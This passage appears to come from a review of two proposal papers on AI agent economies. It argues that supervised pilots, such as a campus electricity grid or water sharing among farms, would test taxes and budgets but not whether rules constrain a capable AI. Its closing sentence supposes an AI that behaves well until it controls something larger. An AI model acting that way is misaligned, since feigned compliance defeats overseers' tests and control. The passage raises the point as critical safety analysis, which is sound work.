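Both papers are proposals and report no tests of the complete system. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's electricity grid or dividing water among farms in one district. These pilots would be a good way to test whether taxes and equal budgets work, and they would expose many ordinary faults. They would give much weaker evidence about whether the rules could constrain an AI capable of breaking them, because such an AI might have little to gain from a campus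 grid and good reason to behave well until it controlled something larger.
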